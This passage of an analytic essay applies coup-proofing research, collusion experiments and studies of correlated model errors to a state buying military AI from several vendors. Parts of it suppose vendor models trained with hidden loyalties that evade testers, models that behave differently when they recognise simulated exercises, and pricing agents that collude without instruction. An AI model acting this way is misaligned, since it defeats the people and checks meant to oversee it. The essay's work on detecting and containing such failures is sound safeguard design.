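Counterbalancing is more clearly linked to whether coups succeed. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, combined new data on state security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterweights, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist. Barriers to coordination between the forces, which are central to Powell's theory, mattered less.

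The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that four of the sixteen coup attempts the book examines succeeded, compared with nearly half of all attempts. Case studies can show what soldiers did and why, but sixteen are too few to establish how often a counterweight works.

A presidential guard has an incentive to defend the ruler, who provides its pay and standing. Army officers who take power may abolish the guard, so even members who care nothing for the ruler could lose their careers. Iraq's secret police had a more extreme reason to stay loyal. Quinlivan argues that their part in the regime's crimes left them unable to change sides. Kurdish rebels captured a prison that 300 secret policemen and guards were defending, and a journalist reported that none of the defenders survived.

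Syria came close to a fight between rival guards in 1984. President Hafez al-Asad had been seriously ill, and he suspected his brother Rifaat of planning to replace him. Rifaat's Defence Companies, with four brigades, were the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to strengthen the Republican Guard. The two sides faced each other for about a month, during which sheikhs of one religious community reportedly ordered their followers to leave the Defence Companies. Rifaat accepted his brother's authority at a face-to-face meeting. Asad later sent him abroad and cut the Defence Companies back to an ordinary army division.

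The largest force in the capital lost because several others were willing to oppose it together. It also mattered that Asad was alive and could tell them whom to oppose. If he had died, the commanders might have divided differently.

Counterweights create risks even when they work. De Bruin (2020) argues in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* that the regular army's resentment of them can provoke new coup attempts. She also finds that attempts against counterbalanced regimes escalate to civil war more often, a danger Sudan illustrates.

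Jonathan Powell describes another route to war in *Trading Coups for Civil War* (2014), which finds that having more counterweights significantly raises a state's risk of civil conflict. Divided armies are worse at fighting rebels, and Powell (2017) adds that the greatest problems arise when a ruler who fears a coup won't send his guards away from the capital. The same weakness appears in foreign wars. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria gave its new Soviet tanks to units it was holding back, so the divisions that opened the attack fought with older ones. Iraq's chief of staff said that the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

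### The year after a new force appears

De Bruin finds that creating a new counterweight raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Officers who see money and prestige going to a rival have a reason to act soon, before it has trained and armed and become harder to defeat.

A new guard makes coups less likely to succeed, but a rise in attempts can cancel that benefit for a time, as some invented figures show. Suppose a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so his yearly chance of losing power is 2%. A new guard cuts the success rate to 30%, but attempts double in its first year, which raises his risk that year to 8% × 0.3, or 2.4%. When attempts return to 4%, his risk falls to 1.2% a year, and by the end of the second year he is better off overall. The first year is more dangerous than before if attempts multiply by more than the old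 success rate divided by the new one, about 1.7 in this example.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to split their forces despite the risk of retaliation, and links their success to timing. A good time may be just after a failed coup, because the officers most likely to retaliate have often been dismissed or jailed.

A state that goes from two vendors to six by adding one at a time could face this risk four times. Starting with all six avoids most of it, because no vendor loses an existing share. If six suitable companies are not yet available, the state can write the later reductions in share into the first contracts so that the vendors expect them.

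### How reliable is the record?

Rulers create guard units when they feel threatened. Iraq made Military Security an independent agency in 1992, after Saddam detected disturbances in the army. Countries with many rival forces may therefore have more coup attempts because their rulers correctly expected them and built the forces in response. Researchers can adjust for poverty or earlier coups, but not for a ruler's private information about plots. This could explain part of the rising side of Böhmelt and Pilster's curve, since the most frightened rulers may create the most forces.

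Holger Albrecht called his 2015 study of coups in the Middle East and North Africa *The Myth of Coup-Proofing*. A ruler's survival is weak evidence that his guards worked. All three regimes that Quinlivan compared were still in power when he wrote, so his comparison includes no regime that had fallen.

Broader tests have not shown counterbalancing to be among the strongest influences on coups. Gassebner and colleagues (2016) examined 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, running more than three million versions of their statistical model to see which results held up. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. Gutmann, a co-author, later reviewed De Bruin's book for a journal of the Peace Research Institute Oslo. He wrote that his own work had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and he considered this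 consistent with her findings. He also wanted to see how her results for coup success changed with different measures.

*Coup-proofing*, the article on measurement, notes that the estimated effects of rival units vary with the type of force, the data and the stage of the coup. Iraq shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its Popular Army, a party militia, may have had 650,000 members at one point in the war with Iran. By headcount it would have been one of the country's largest forces, but it was poorly trained and frequently collapsed when Iranian troops attacked.

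### Which causes have a counterpart in software

Quinlivan compares competing security agencies to a market in which several sellers serve one demanding buyer. AI vendors would be in much the same position, but those agencies were staffed by people. The record of rival guard units applies to vendors only to the extent that the same causes operate in companies and their machines.

A robot would not resent losing its place to another company's robot unless training had given it a wish to stay in service, but the company's leaders and investors might resent it strongly. A vendor whose share of the contract fell from a half to a third would lose income and perhaps the hope of becoming the only supplier, and would probably respond with lobbying or a lawsuit. Discontented officers already have armed followers, while the leaders of a company that had been honest until then would first have to train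 a secret loyalty into a model, hide it from the testers and get the model into service. The first year should therefore be less dangerous with vendors than with guard units, unless a vendor's subverted models are already in the field when the state announces the change.

In human coups, soldiers' reluctance to fire on comrades helps the plotters by discouraging loyal troops from resisting, but it also keeps many coups short. Separate guard units have weaker ties to the army, so they may be more willing to fight it, which would raise the risk of civil war.

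Robots have no such feelings, but weapons can carry identification systems that stop them from firing on their own side. During a coup, a subverted vendor's robots would still send the friendly signal. If the other vendors' robots can never fire on a machine that sends it, they can't resist by force. Someone must be able to withdraw the signal from one vendor's machines. Whoever can do that alone could also mark loyal machines as enemies, so the state should make withdrawing the signal one of the orders that need a majority of vendors.

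Machines might also fight before anyone has time to negotiate. Asad and his brother Rifaat had a month to back down, and much of the pressure on Rifaat came from people who could leave his force. The state could train honest systems to block roads and disable weapons before destroying anything, which would slow a fight down but make those systems somewhat less likely to win it.

The incentive to resist was the most important cause in De Bruin's study. A model has no career or pension to defend, but if vendor A takes power, vendor B can expect to lose its contract and perhaps its independence. B's leaders can't do much during a coup unless they can command their robots directly, and giving them that power would create the danger the state wanted to avoid. Their incentive therefore has to work before a coup, by making them train and test their systems carefully to oppose an illegal seizure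 of power.

Such training could be more dependable than a guard's self-interest, because a guard may join the plotters if they offer a better deal. It could also fail completely, because a mistake in one vendor's training may make all its robots stand aside together, whereas some human units resist when others waver. The state could at least rehearse by running thousands of simulated coups in which each vendor's systems take a turn as the attacker, a test that the Special Republican Guard apparently never had. The results would be weaker evidence if the models could recognise the exercises and behave differently in them.

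AI vendors differ from guard units most in how many people must coordinate a plot. Suppose a human plot needs twenty unit commanders, each of whom has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the heads of two AI companies can commit all their systems to the plot, that chance rises to 0.95², or about 90%. They might also need help from engineers, which would lower the figure, but obedient AI staff could replace many of them.

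Army plotters may also overestimate how much help they need. Quinlivan argues that well-trained officers assume they must defeat the parallel force in battle, so they try to recruit more units and exchange more messages, which makes them more likely to be discovered. A plotter with a capable AI adviser could estimate the help needed more accurately and approach fewer people.

If counterweights defeat coups mainly because someone resists, as De Bruin's results suggest, then the state loses only a secondary protection when coordination becomes easy. The loss would be more serious if Powell's theory were the full explanation.

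### Why the minimum at two does not give the number of vendors

Böhmelt and Pilster's curve counts organisations, each containing thousands of people who could refuse, desert or inform on a plot. A force with two AI vendors may have only two independent decision-makers, because everything that runs one company's model can share the same hidden disposition. Additional vendors supply some of the independence that soldiers used to supply within a single army. Six equal vendors are therefore not necessarily too many, even though six is far past the best number on the curve.

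The rise beyond two also depends on causes that may not apply to vendors. If fragmented forces invite coups because officers expect their many rivals to hesitate, training the honest systems to resist removes part of that cause. If the rise occurs because frightened rulers create more guard units, it is not evidence about a state that chooses six vendors in peacetime to meet a known threshold.

National totals can also hide the balance that decides a coup. By the rough count above, Iraq had an effective number of 1.9, close to the supposed best point. But Saddam kept most of those troops away from Baghdad, so the balance in the capital differed from the national one.

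Finally, the studies measure whether rulers survive attacks by their own forces. Saddam's guards protected him personally, and would have done so even if an Iraqi court had ordered his removal. Vendors for a constitutional state must also refuse illegal orders from its legitimate leader. Coup attempts fall as the number of organisations rises to two, and coups fail more often against counterbalanced regimes, but neither finding measures how well a divided force resists such orders.

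## What the study of collusion says about small numbers

Rival guard units seldom had to bargain with each other, but AI vendors would meet again at every contract, upgrade and audit. Companies that meet this often can learn to compete less hard without making an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. Each company cooperates because it expects the others to retaliate if it stops. Economists have asked for almost a century how few sellers a market must have for this to happen, and most of their answers fall between two and five. They were studying prices, however, so their numbers apply to AI vendors only as far as what the vendors might do together resembles keeping prices high.

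### How patient the sellers must be

The standard model of collusion is a game that the same firms play repeatedly. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) uses a simple version in which *N* firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If all the firms charge the same high price, they share a total profit of *π* each period, so each gets *π*/*N*. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and nearly all of *π*, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

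Let *δ* be what a pound of next period's profit is worth to a firm today. A firm that keeps to the high price can expect *π*/*N* now, *δπ*/*N* from the next period, *δ*²*π*/*N* from the one after, and so on, which adds up to *π*/(*N*(1 − *δ*)). Collusion lasts only if this is at least the *π* that a firm could take by cheating:

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*

Two firms therefore need a *δ* of at least 0.50, three need 0.67, four need 0.75 and five need 0.80. Each added firm makes collusion harder, because it shrinks every firm's share of the high profits but doesn't reduce the profit a firm can make by cheating.

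The value of *δ* depends on interest rates and on how likely the firms are to compete again. If a vendor values a pound next year at 91p and thinks there is a 90% chance that the army will still be buying from the same companies, its *δ* is about 0.82, high enough for five vendors to collude. If the army instead buys everything in one large contest every five years, *δ* from one contest to the next is only 0.82⁵, or about 0.37, which is too low for even two vendors to collude. Rare, large contracts therefore discourage collusion on price, though they also commit the army to each choice for longer.

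If the vendors have unequal shares, the smallest has the strongest reason to cheat. A firm with a share *x* of the profit needs a *δ* of at least 1 − *x*. With a 60/20/20 division, the two small vendors need 0.80, the same as each of five equal vendors would need.

Collusion can last when this condition holds, but firms may still fail to collude. Even if *δ* is high enough for collusion, they could compete fiercely forever, since a firm gains nothing by raising its price alone. To learn which happens, economists have had people play the firms in laboratories and paid them according to their profits.

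### Where few ends and many begins

In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had 84 people run imaginary firms for 25 rounds. The markets had two, three, four or five firms, with six markets of each size. The players chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Colluding firms would hold output down, so the researchers compared actual output with what firms would produce if each sought only its own profit.

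| Firms in the market | Output relative to the non-cooperative prediction | Ratio if the firms colluded fully |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.60 |

On average, the pairs got a little under halfway to full collusion, and the larger groups hardly moved towards it. Two of the six pairs colluded, and none of the larger groups did. Six groups of each size is a small sample, but *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) found that tacit collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four. It combined earlier experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants.

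In an older theoretical paper, *A simple model of imperfect competition*, Selten (1973) put the dividing line higher, at five firms, and concluded that four are few and six are many. In his model, firms can sign enforceable agreements to limit output, so no member of a cartel can cheat. Each firm decides only whether to take part in the bargaining.

In Selten's units, a cartel of all the firms earns 1/4, so each of *N* members gets 1/(4*N*). A firm that stays out while the rest restrict their output earns 1/16. With four firms, a member also gets 1/16, so nobody gains by staying out. With five, a member gets 1/20, so every firm would rather stay out and let the others form the cartel. Selten calculates that the chance of a working cartel drops from 100% with four firms to 22% with five and about 1% with six.

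The two lines are in different places because they mark different obstacles. In the laboratory, the firms had trouble reaching a bargain, and nobody could enforce one. Selten's model removes both difficulties, leaving only the temptation to let others make the sacrifice.

### Whether the number itself matters

Adding firms to a market also changes their incentives, so the experiments might be measuring the effect of incentives rather than of the number of firms. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tried to separate the two with 360 participants. They first repeated the usual design and found, as others had, that pairs colluded more than groups of four. They then made each firm's profit depend on the average output of its rivals instead of the total, which kept the rewards for colluding and for cheating the same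 at every group size. The difference disappeared, and output was 98% of the non-cooperative prediction with two firms, 99% with three and 100% with four.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also held the incentives constant, with the same required *δ* for every group size, but got the opposite result. Their players faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Cooperation still fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine, and the players in groups of four or more almost never all cooperated at once.

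They attribute this to players' doubt that the others will cooperate. Suppose a player thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of starting by cooperating. The chance that they all will is 50% in a pair, 25% in a group of three and 12.5% in a group of four, so a cautious player in a larger group starts by defecting.

Differences in design may explain why the experiments disagree. Hanaki and Masiliūnas ran a fixed 20 rounds, so players could not be punished for what they did in the last one. Their firms also colluded so little, whatever their number, that adding more could not reduce collusion much. Martínez-Martínez and Normann ended each game at a random moment, which gives cooperation a better chance. Vendors would have no fixed last round either, so the second design fits their situation better. But the results from Hanaki and Masiliūnas still give a buyer good reason to examine what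 vendors gain by cooperating before it pays for a fourth vendor.

Three is the hardest number to judge. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment, groups of three learned to cooperate with practice, cooperating 45 percentage points more in the last seven of their 21 games than in the first seven. Larger groups did not become more cooperative. Time has a similar effect on prices. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) had fixed groups play 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Three of the six duopolies settled on full collusion, but none of the six four-firm markets did. An earlier experiment of the same length, which Oechssler and colleagues set out to check, had found that groups of three also drifted into collusion. Three vendors that look competitive in their first years may therefore begin to collude later.

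### What talking changes

None of the players so far could talk to one another, but Fonseca and Normann let theirs do so. Their 168 students set prices between 0 and 100 in markets of two, four, six or eight firms, and the firm with the lowest price made all the sales. In most sessions, the players could not communicate until the second half, when they could send one another typed messages for a minute before each round and make non-binding promises.

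| Firms in the market | Average selling price without messages | Average selling price with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets when firms could talk. After a minute of chat, eight firms charged about as much as two that couldn't talk. The theory didn't predict this, because talk doesn't change the reward for cheating. After the twentieth round, there was a five-in-six chance of each further round. If that chance is treated as *δ*, the theory implies that six firms could just sustain collusion and eight could not, yet the eight kept their prices far above cost.

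Prices also stayed higher after the firms stopped communicating. Fonseca and Normann ran six more four-firm markets in the reverse order, with messages first. After the messages stopped, the average price was 67, compared with 6 for groups of four that had never communicated. The price drifted down over time, and the size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few markets. Practice alone doesn't explain the gap, since a control group of four-firm markets that played both halves without messages had an average price of about 3 in the first half and 6 in the second.

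Messages helped groups of four the most, raising their prices by 75 points, compared with 43 for pairs. Pairs needed messages less because they were already doing fairly well without them. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) conclude more generally, in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, that firms have less reason to set up a cartel where tacit collusion comes easily. An investigator who searches two vendors' records for secret messages may therefore find none, even if the two have been sparing each other for years. Four vendors would probably have had to exchange messages, which an investigator could find.

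A state that relies on several vendors should therefore worry as much about their private contacts as about their number. Some contact is unavoidable, since the vendors' robots have to share a battlefield and their engineers may have to audit one another's models. The state can send its own staff to meetings between vendors and keep the records. It can also limit the messages that the vendors' systems exchange during a vote to signed answers on numbered orders, which leaves little room for bargaining.

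### When software sets the prices

Vendors' systems might also collude without their leaders' knowledge. The early evidence came from pricing programs. Calvano and co-authors (2020) showed that simple programs that learned by trial and error could end up charging above competitive prices, even though nobody had told them to and they couldn't communicate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found the same with language models.

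*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains why the second result was more worrying. The older programs often needed long training, and a competitor might exploit them, while a language model can work in many markets from plain written instructions. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models may also reach high prices faster, and they do so under a range of instructions.

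Most of this work pitted copies of one model against each other, but a state that buys from several vendors would have a mixture. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested markets of four firms with models from different developers and found that mixing alone did not reduce collusion. There is a good argument that it should, because firms that collude without communicating have to settle on the same price and predict how the others will react to a cut, which is easier for a model if its rivals work the same way. The market never settled on a stable price if two of the four firms used a GPT model, but mixtures of the other three models settled as reliably as four copies of the same one.

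So the choice of models mattered more than their variety. A single participant could determine how high or how stable prices were. Unstable prices don't necessarily mean a market is competitive, since they can fluctuate well above cost. A buyer can't infer from four brand names that four systems will act independently, but it can test the intended mixture in thousands of simulated dealings before signing the contracts.

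*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* studies models that differ in how far ahead they plan and how much they can see of their rivals' past prices. The collusion condition suggests why both should matter. With equal shares, even the least patient firm has to meet the condition, so one impatient vendor among three can end the collusion. The others could buy its cooperation with a larger share of the profit, unless the state has fixed the shares. Firms also can't punish a price cut they can't see, which is an argument for sealed bids.

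### Why a joint coup is different

All of this depends on the firms dealing with each other again. Two companies that seize power together do it once, and a partner who cheats can leave the other unable to retaliate. In that case *δ* is zero, and the collusion condition fails for any number of firms. Whether such partners would trust each other is a question about one-off coalitions, for which the stable numbers were quite different.

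In an experiment reported in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies* (Orzen, 2007), some players met new rivals every round and others kept the same ones. Keeping the same rivals raised prices substantially in markets with two sellers but hardly at all in markets with four. Pairs owe much of their success at colluding to repetition, so the finding that "two are few" is weak evidence about an act that two companies can commit only once.

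Selten's threshold of five firms doesn't apply to AI vendors either. It depends on a firm outside a cartel profiting from the high prices that the members maintain. A vendor that stays out of a successful coup gets none of the gains and may be the first company the new rulers close. Vendors therefore have a reason to join a plot that looks likely to succeed, however many of them there are.

The months before a coup are more like the repeated game, because the plotters have to hide altered models and pass one another's audits, and any of them could go to the authorities at any time. In Oechssler and colleagues' experiment, half the pairs colluded even though the players could see how many rounds remained. In theory, a known final date should undermine such cooperation, since nobody can be punished after it and everyone can work backwards from there.

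### Keeping quiet about each other's faults

Vendors could also do serious harm without planning a coup. If each audits the others' models, as Forethought recommends, each will find faults that a rival would prefer to hide. A vendor that reports them can expect a harsh audit in return. Two vendors might each start leaving awkward results out of their reports without ever discussing it. A secret loyalty might first show up as an odd test result, and auditors used to overlooking such results could miss it.

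This is a repeated game, but the number of vendors affects it differently. Suppose vendor A finds a fault in vendor B's model. If A reports it, the state moves orders worth *L* from B to the other vendors in equal parts, so A gains *L*/(*N* − 1). In the next period B reports a fault of A's, and A loses *L*. A keeps quiet if the loss, discounted by *δ*, is at least as large as the gain:

*δ* ≥ 1/(*N* − 1)

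| Vendors | Lowest *δ* at which firms can keep prices high | Lowest *δ* at which a vendor keeps quiet about a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The two columns move in opposite directions. A firm that undercuts its rivals takes the whole market no matter how many rivals it has, but a vendor that reports a fault shares the benefit with every other vendor and faces the retaliation alone. The more vendors there are, the more reason each has to leave the reporting to another.

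The state can change this by giving all of B's lost orders to the vendor that reported the fault. A then gains *L* now and loses *L* later, so it reports if it prefers money now to money later, however many vendors there are. Fixing each vendor's share of the contract would reduce racing between vendors, but it would also remove this reward. The state could fix the shares for most of the force and reserve a small part, perhaps a tenth, for vendors whose reports prove correct.

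The model understates the case for large numbers in one respect, because people also report faults when they think it is right. Suppose that in any year each vendor that knows of a fault has a 20% chance of reporting it, either for reasons of conscience or because an employee leaks it. With two vendors, only one rival can report the fault, so it stays hidden for the year 80% of the time. With three vendors it stays hidden 64% of the time, and with five, 41%. A vendor with no faults of its own also has no reason to fear retaliation, but there may be no such vendor at the frontier.

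Secrecy can help the state as well as the vendors. B can retaliate only if it knows who reported it. With two vendors, B knows that A did it, but with three it has two suspects and may hesitate to retaliate against an innocent one. The state should still send each audit result to all the vendors and a court, but without naming the company that produced it. Reports could also come from the state's own inspectors, which would make the source harder to guess and let even two vendors report each other in some safety.

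### Rewards for the first to confess

When vendors have committed a crime together, their silence is more dangerous and they have more to lose by breaking it. Competition authorities in many countries deal with cartels by sparing the first member to confess and punishing the rest in full. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first.

Suppose each vendor gains 20 if a plot stays secret, loses 100 if convicted, and loses nothing if it is the first to confess. If several confess at once, chance decides who was first. With two vendors, if each thinks the other has a 10% chance of confessing, silence is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8. Confessing is worth −5, because the other may also confess and be first, so both stay silent.

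With five vendors in the plot, each with the same 10% chance of confessing, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the other four confesses. Silence is now worth about −21 and confession about −18, so confession is the better choice. With four vendors, silence is still slightly better. Fear that the other would move first was the main danger in the standoff between two armed vendors, but here it helps the state because it gives each vendor a reason to confess.

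A state with only two vendors can get the same effect with money. In the example, a reward of 14 for the first vendor to confess is enough to make confession the better choice. The state could also pay individual engineers, who have less to lose than the company and may be the only people who can prove what happened.

The figures are based on the assumption that confessing is safe. In an executive coup, the head of state may control the prosecutors, and a vendor that confessed to them would be informing the plotters. The offer therefore has to come from a body that the head of state can't dismiss quickly, such as a court or a committee that includes the opposition, and the law has to guarantee it in advance. That body also needs the power to take the affected models out of service at once, because a subverted model can't be left in charge of weapons even if the company is forgiven.

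Large rewards lead to false and delayed reports. A vendor could falsely accuse a rival shortly before a contract renewal, or hold back reports of real faults until reporting them pays best. The state should pay only after its own experts have reproduced the fault, and should pay less for faults the reporter has known about for a long time.

Rewards for confessing work only on someone who knows there is something to confess. If a hacker or a careless supplier put the same flaw into three companies' models without their knowledge, none of the three could report it to claim a reward.

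## How shared origins reduce the real number of vendors

If three companies' models share a flaw, a majority vote among them can't correct it, because the vendors that should outvote the faulty one have the same fault. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or influence makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. How well several vendors protect a state therefore depends on how often they misjudge the same orders, and seven vendors that usually err together can protect it less well than three that don't.

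### How many votes the vendors are worth

Give a vendor a score of 1 when it misjudges an order and 0 when it judges it correctly. Averaging several vendors' scores evens out their individual mistakes, which is why a majority can be more reliable than one vendor. If a single vendor's score has a variance of *v*, the average of *N* independent scores has a variance of only *v*/*N*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two vendors' errors, which is 0 if one vendor's mistakes give no clue to the other's and 1 if they always err together. With the same *ρ* for every pair, the variance of the average rises to *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*. The number of independent votes that would have the same variance is:

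effective votes = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

At a *ρ* of 0.5, three vendors count as 1.5 votes and seven count as 1.75. Adding more vendors never brings the total to two, because it always stays below 1/*ρ*. At a *ρ* of 0.2, three vendors count as 2.1 votes, which is more than any number of vendors could reach at 0.5. Counting the companies on the Pentagon's list of suppliers would give *N* but not *ρ*.

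By the same formula, another vendor adds more if its errors are unrelated to those of the existing vendors. Suppose three vendors' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, which makes them worth 1.36 independent votes. A fourth vendor with the same correlation raises this to 1.43. If the fourth vendor's errors are unrelated to the others', the average correlation falls to 0.3 and the four are worth 2.1 votes.

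Under a concurrence rule, correlated errors make the vendors more likely to approve an unlawful order but less likely to block a lawful one. If two vendors each err 5% of the time and their errors have a correlation *ρ* of 0.5, both wrongly accept an unlawful order 2.6% of the time, about ten times the 0.25% for independent vendors. The chance of a deadlock, in which at least one wrongly refuses a lawful order, falls from 9.75% to 7.4% because the two behave more like a single vendor.

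### A two-out-of-three vote with a common cause

With independent errors of 5%, a two-out-of-three vote goes wrong 0.725% of the time. Now suppose that some of each vendor's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a legal loophole that fools every model. Let *c* be the chance of this on a given order, and *q* the chance that a vendor errs when the common cause is absent. The vote fails whenever the common cause is present, and otherwise only if at least two vendors err separately:

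chance of a wrong majority = *c* + (1 − *c*)(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

If a fifth of each vendor's errors have a common cause, *c* is 1%, and *q* has to be about 4% to keep each vendor's total at 5%. The vote then goes wrong 1.5% of the time, twice as often as before. The last column of the table shows the risk that remains no matter how many vendors there are.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Two of three must accept | Three of five must accept | Lowest possible with any number of vendors |
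|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.725% | 0.12% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In this model *ρ* is close to the share of errors with a common cause, so *ρ* is about 0.5 in the bottom row. In that row, going from three vendors to five lowers the risk from 2.7% to 2.5%. Keeping three vendors and removing half of the common cause would lower it to 1.4%.

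A common cause of subversion can make it far more likely that all vendors are subverted at once, even when it barely changes the overall risk of a seizure. Suppose six vendors each supply an equal share of the force, control of 20% of the force is enough for a seizure, and each vendor has a 5% chance of being subverted. A seizure then takes at least two subverted vendors. The chance of that is 3.3% if subversions are independent and 3.2% if a fifth of each vendor's risk comes from a common cause. But the common cause raises the chance of losing all six at once from one in 64 million to 1%, and that would leave no vendor to resist the seizure, while four might still resist if only two were subverted.

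### Programs that failed together

The Space Shuttle ran four computers on the same software. A vote among them could catch a broken processor but not a programming mistake, because all four would produce the same wrong answer. To guard against such mistakes, a fifth computer ran software that a separate team had written.

Separate teams can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

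Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

The students' mistakes were often subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half the faults occurred in two or more programs, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

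Different vendors' systems may fail together because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Testing may also remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If it does, an army's acceptance tests could make each vendor's system more reliable while making their failures more correlated.

Some supporters of using several programs disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed what they did. They had originally concluded only that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that it never works.

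Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the tool often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs from different tools in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. One common error was computing the wrong circle around three points.

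Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of the benefit came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. No group of three failed more than 419 times, but in the worst groups the vote could not remove a fault that at least two members shared.

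### How alike AI models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied errors outside coding in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the second, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

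Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made somewhat more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after controlling for shared companies and other common features. A buyer that insists on the most capable models may therefore be choosing the ones most likely to fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers.

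They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. The relationship weakened but did not disappear when the researchers allowed for accuracy. This is a problem for vendors that audit one another, because an auditor could approve a rival's fault if its own model shares it, even when both companies are honest.

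Answering legal questions is closer to judging an order than answering general-knowledge questions is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

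Some of the errors that models appear to share are errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had given the same answer and the test had marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Flawed questions like these make models' mistakes look more alike than they are, although they were a tiny part of a test with over 12,000 questions.

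Several studies from 2026 apply the effective-votes formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same ability would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

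*SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and instructions that checked product labels for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten models choose the better of two answers, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The last column of the table applies each study's correlation to three vendors.

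| Study | Voters | Average correlation | Effective votes | Effective votes if there were only three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The studies disagree about how much it helps to buy from different companies. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found almost no difference, and each of his three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, those seven models were worth 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the original nine models were worth.

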